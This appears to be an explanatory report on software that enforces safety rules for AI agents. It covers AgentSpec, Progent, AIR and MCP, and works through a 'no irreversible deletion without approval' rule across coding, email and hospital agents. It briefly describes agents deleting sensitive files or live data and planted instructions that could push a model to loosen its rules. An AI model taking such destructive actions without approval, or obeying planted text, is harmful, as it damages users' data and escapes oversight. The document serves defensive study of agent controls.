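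GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%, although its average success rate was about 61%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2% (0.612⁸), so GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

The same reasoning applies to newer results. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 91.9% in retail is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 51%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 91.9%, if it always fails the same tasks. The remedies differ because a company can send a known type of difficult request to a person, but it can't do this when any request might fail.

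### How AgentSpec enforces a rule

Software outside the model can apply a rule in the same way every time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule has three parts:

1. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to use a certain tool, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task.
2. The check is a list of conditions, which must all be true for the rule to apply. Each condition is a short program that returns true or false.
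3. The enforcement is what happens next. The software can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it plan again.

The retailer could write its deletion rule like this:

```
rule @approve_live_deletion
trigger run_sql
check
    is_live_database
    removes_rows
    !has_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to run a database command, the software checks whether the agent is connected to the live database, whether the command removes rows, and whether approval is missing (the exclamation mark means "not"). If all three are true, it prompts the user for approval before running the command. The software enforces the rule even if the model would not have followed it.

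Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. A household-robot agent received hazardous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, and similar safe ones. A driving agent faced eight situations in which it had previously broken traffic laws or failed to finish its journey. The researchers compared hand-written rules with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

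| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | Prevented every hazard | Caught 70.96% of hazards |
| Driving | Succeeded in all 8 situations | Succeeded in 5 of 8 |

The AgentSpec paper reports that the hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe code, but they flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the bug it was supposed to contain. People who reviewed the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the experiment never tested the deletion rule.

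The robot became safer, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checks took less than three milliseconds on average for both the coding agent and the robot.

Some of the rules that o1 wrote failed because they were too narrow. A rule protecting configuration files covered only the files named in o1's examples, and a speed limit for bad weather applied only to the fast lane. Others failed because they were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so prevented the robot from watering a plant.

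The robot results also show why a rule's measured accuracy may not hold elsewhere. Of the tasks that o1's rules stopped, 95.56% were hazardous. If the test had equal numbers of hazardous and safe tasks, the rules must have stopped about 3.3% of the safe ones. In a home where only 1% of tasks are hazardous, the same rules would stop about 71 hazardous and 326 safe tasks in every 10,000. Only 18% of the stopped tasks would be hazardous, and the owner might soon switch the rules off.

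### Moving the rules to another agent

The AgentSpec experiments show that one language can express rules for very different agents. Each agent had its own rules, however, so the experiments don't show that a rule can move from one kind of agent to another. When Wang and colleagues call their rules generalisable, they mean that one rule covers many cases for the same agent. A single rule about pouring, for example, prevented 96 hazards. The driving rules came from an earlier project and worked in AgentSpec, but they controlled the same driving software as in that project.

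*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when rules are moved between deployments. Progent allows or forbids a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might let an agent send messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules for each task and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether a change would allow anything new. If so, the change needs approval, while changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

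On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% when every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

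The researchers then connected the same simulated tools to three other agent systems: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands. Successful attacks fell to around 1% in each. This is good evidence that rules about tool calls can keep working when the harness changes but the tools stay the same. But a model wrote new rules for each task, so the researchers mainly transferred the method rather than one fixed set of rules. They also didn't test a change like the one from a shop to a hospital, where both the tools and the meaning of harm differ.

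### One deletion rule in three deployments

Suppose a coding agent, an email assistant and the hospital's scheduling agent must all follow the rule "no irreversible deletion without approval". The table shows what each organisation would have to work out before software could enforce the rule.

| Part of the rule | Coding agent | Email assistant | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to check | Database commands, file commands, changes to a table's structure | Emptying the bin, creating a filter that deletes mail | Cancelling or moving an appointment |
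| What is irreversible | Losing rows added since the last backup, or files with no other copy | Removing a message from the bin, but not moving it there | Giving up a slot that another patient then takes |
| Who may approve | Whoever is responsible for the live data | The mailbox's owner, unless the company must keep the message | The patient for one appointment, the clinic for a whole day's list |
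| What the check must see | Which database is connected, when the last backup ran | How long the bin keeps messages, any duty to keep them | Who is asking, whether anyone has taken the slot |

Replacing the tool names is easier than finding every action that can have the same effect. A check that looks for the word "delete" would miss a change to a table's structure, which may be what destroyed the data at Replit. In the email assistant, a new filter deletes nothing when the agent creates it, but it could delete every invoice that arrives next month.

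"Deletion" is arguably the wrong word at the hospital, because a cancelled appointment usually stays in the records. Staff could restore it a minute later, but not once another patient has the slot, even though no data is missing. The check therefore needs current information from the booking system. It should also count cancellations across the whole task, because cancelling 200 appointments is a disaster even though cancelling one at a patient's request is routine. AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's earlier steps, so someone could write this check, but the retailer's rule wouldn't help them do it.

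The enforcement may have to change as well. The retailer's rule requires approval from the user, who is a developer. The hospital agent's user may be a patient, who can approve cancelling their own appointment but not a doctor's whole clinic. For a larger change, the software would have to contact a member of staff and hold the action until they reply.

Several parts can stay the same in all three deployments. The check comes before the action, and approval covers only the items the person saw. Text that the agent reads in a bug report, an email or a patient's message doesn't count as approval. If the software can't tell whether an action is reversible, it treats the action as irreversible. It also records who approved what.

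The organisations could share tests of these parts too. For example, they could give an agent approval to delete one item, then check whether it deletes another. Each organisation would use its own items, such as a table, a message or an appointment.

### General rules and exact rules

The general sentence applies in all three deployments, but someone has to decide what "irreversible" and "approval" mean in each. The retailer's coded rule leaves much less to judgement, but a hospital whose agent has no database command can't use it. Making a rule easier to check usually ties it more closely to particular tools.

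Software can also compare exact rules. Progent's rules are precise statements about names and arguments, so it can work out whether one set allows anything that another forbids. No program could settle this for two paragraphs of ordinary English. But if an exact rule is wrong, the software will apply the mistake every time.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses more general rules. Its triggers are tool names, as in AgentSpec, but its conditions are plain sentences, such as one about copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the agent's own model checks whether they are true. These conditions are easier to reuse because they don't depend on a particular command. But the reliability of the checks depends on the model's judgement, and they made safe household tasks take 44% longer, whereas AgentSpec's checks take a few milliseconds.

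Rules written in plain language can still be too narrow or too broad. One of the rules GPT-5 wrote for AIR covered only a metal fork in a microwave, so it could miss other dangerous objects. Another was a vague warning that a microwave might cause a fire. GPT-5 also proposed "restore deleted file" as a remedy, but the agent often had no way to do this.

Organisations may want different rules even when they use identical tools. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a research laboratory might permit an agent to adjust medication doses automatically, while a hospital might forbid it. A shared rule should therefore leave some decisions to each organisation. The machine-readable policies that SAFE hopes to publish would be most useful if they listed the facts each company must supply, such as which of its actions are irreversible and who can approve them.

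### What shared tool descriptions can do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of arguments in a standard format. Shi and colleagues used MCP to connect their simulated tools to the other agent systems, so a rule that names "delete_message" can work in any of them.

But MCP standardises only the format of a description, not its wording, so another email service might call its tool "trash_thread", or delete messages through a general "update" tool with the status set to "removed". MCP also has an optional hint that marks a tool as destructive. If developers used it consistently, one rule could require approval for every marked tool, whatever its name.

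But developers might disagree about which tools to mark. The developer of a cancellation tool may consider it harmless because the record survives. The developer of a command-line tool has to choose one label for a tool that can list files or erase a disk. A tool's developer also can't know when the retailer last backed up its data or who runs the clinic. A malicious or careless developer could leave a dangerous tool unmarked, so a company shouldn't rely on hints from sources it doesn't trust.

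Software that checks only MCP calls can miss some actions. Shi and colleagues note that when Progent runs as a separate service between the agent and its MCP tools, it can't control tools built into the agent, though the version that developers add to the agent's code can. Shared descriptions therefore save some work on tool names and arguments, but very little on deciding who may approve an action or what information the check needs.

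### Actions that nobody foresaw

Enforced rules can fail to stop actions their writers didn't think of. This is a serious problem for AgentSpec, which lets through any action that no rule mentions. Progent does better with unfamiliar tools because it blocks them by default, but it can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that the task requires. If the hospital's agent is allowed to move appointments, it could move a whole clinic's appointments to next year without calling the cancellation tool. Shi and colleagues explicitly say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

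*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules. It adds that planted text might lead the model to loosen the rules during a task. Progent's approval step is a good defence against this if the approver reads each request carefully.

One reply to the objection is that incidents can supply the missing rules. AIR tests a version of this:

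1. After each use of a relevant tool, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred, using descriptions that people wrote in advance.
2. If one has, the agent tries to limit and repair the damage, then ends the task.
3. It writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident.
4. In later tasks, it compares each plan with the new rules before acting, and the software blocks any plan that matches.

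Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times with each of three agents, keeping the new rules from one round to the next.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The agents learned to avoid incidents they had already had. Nine rules prevented 54 incidents, so the rules must have covered groups of similar tasks. But repeating the same tasks is an easy test, and a rule that blocked too much would also have reduced incidents. In a separate test, AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. However, the agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks, so many may have ended before a false alarm could occur.

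The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection either. People wrote the incident descriptions from the test's own list of risks, so AIR learned to prevent harms that somebody had already foreseen. An unfamiliar kind of harm, such as a clinic moved to next year, wouldn't match any description, so it wouldn't lead to a new rule. The hospital would need a person to notice and record it.

AIR tested the category that AgentSpec's coding agent had refused. Its agent deleted sensitive files in 8 of 30 tasks. AIR detected all eight deletions and produced rules that prevented each from recurring, but the files were already gone. A company could avoid that first loss by adopting a rule from another company's incident. Xiao and colleagues didn't try this, and each of their agents learned only from its own incidents.
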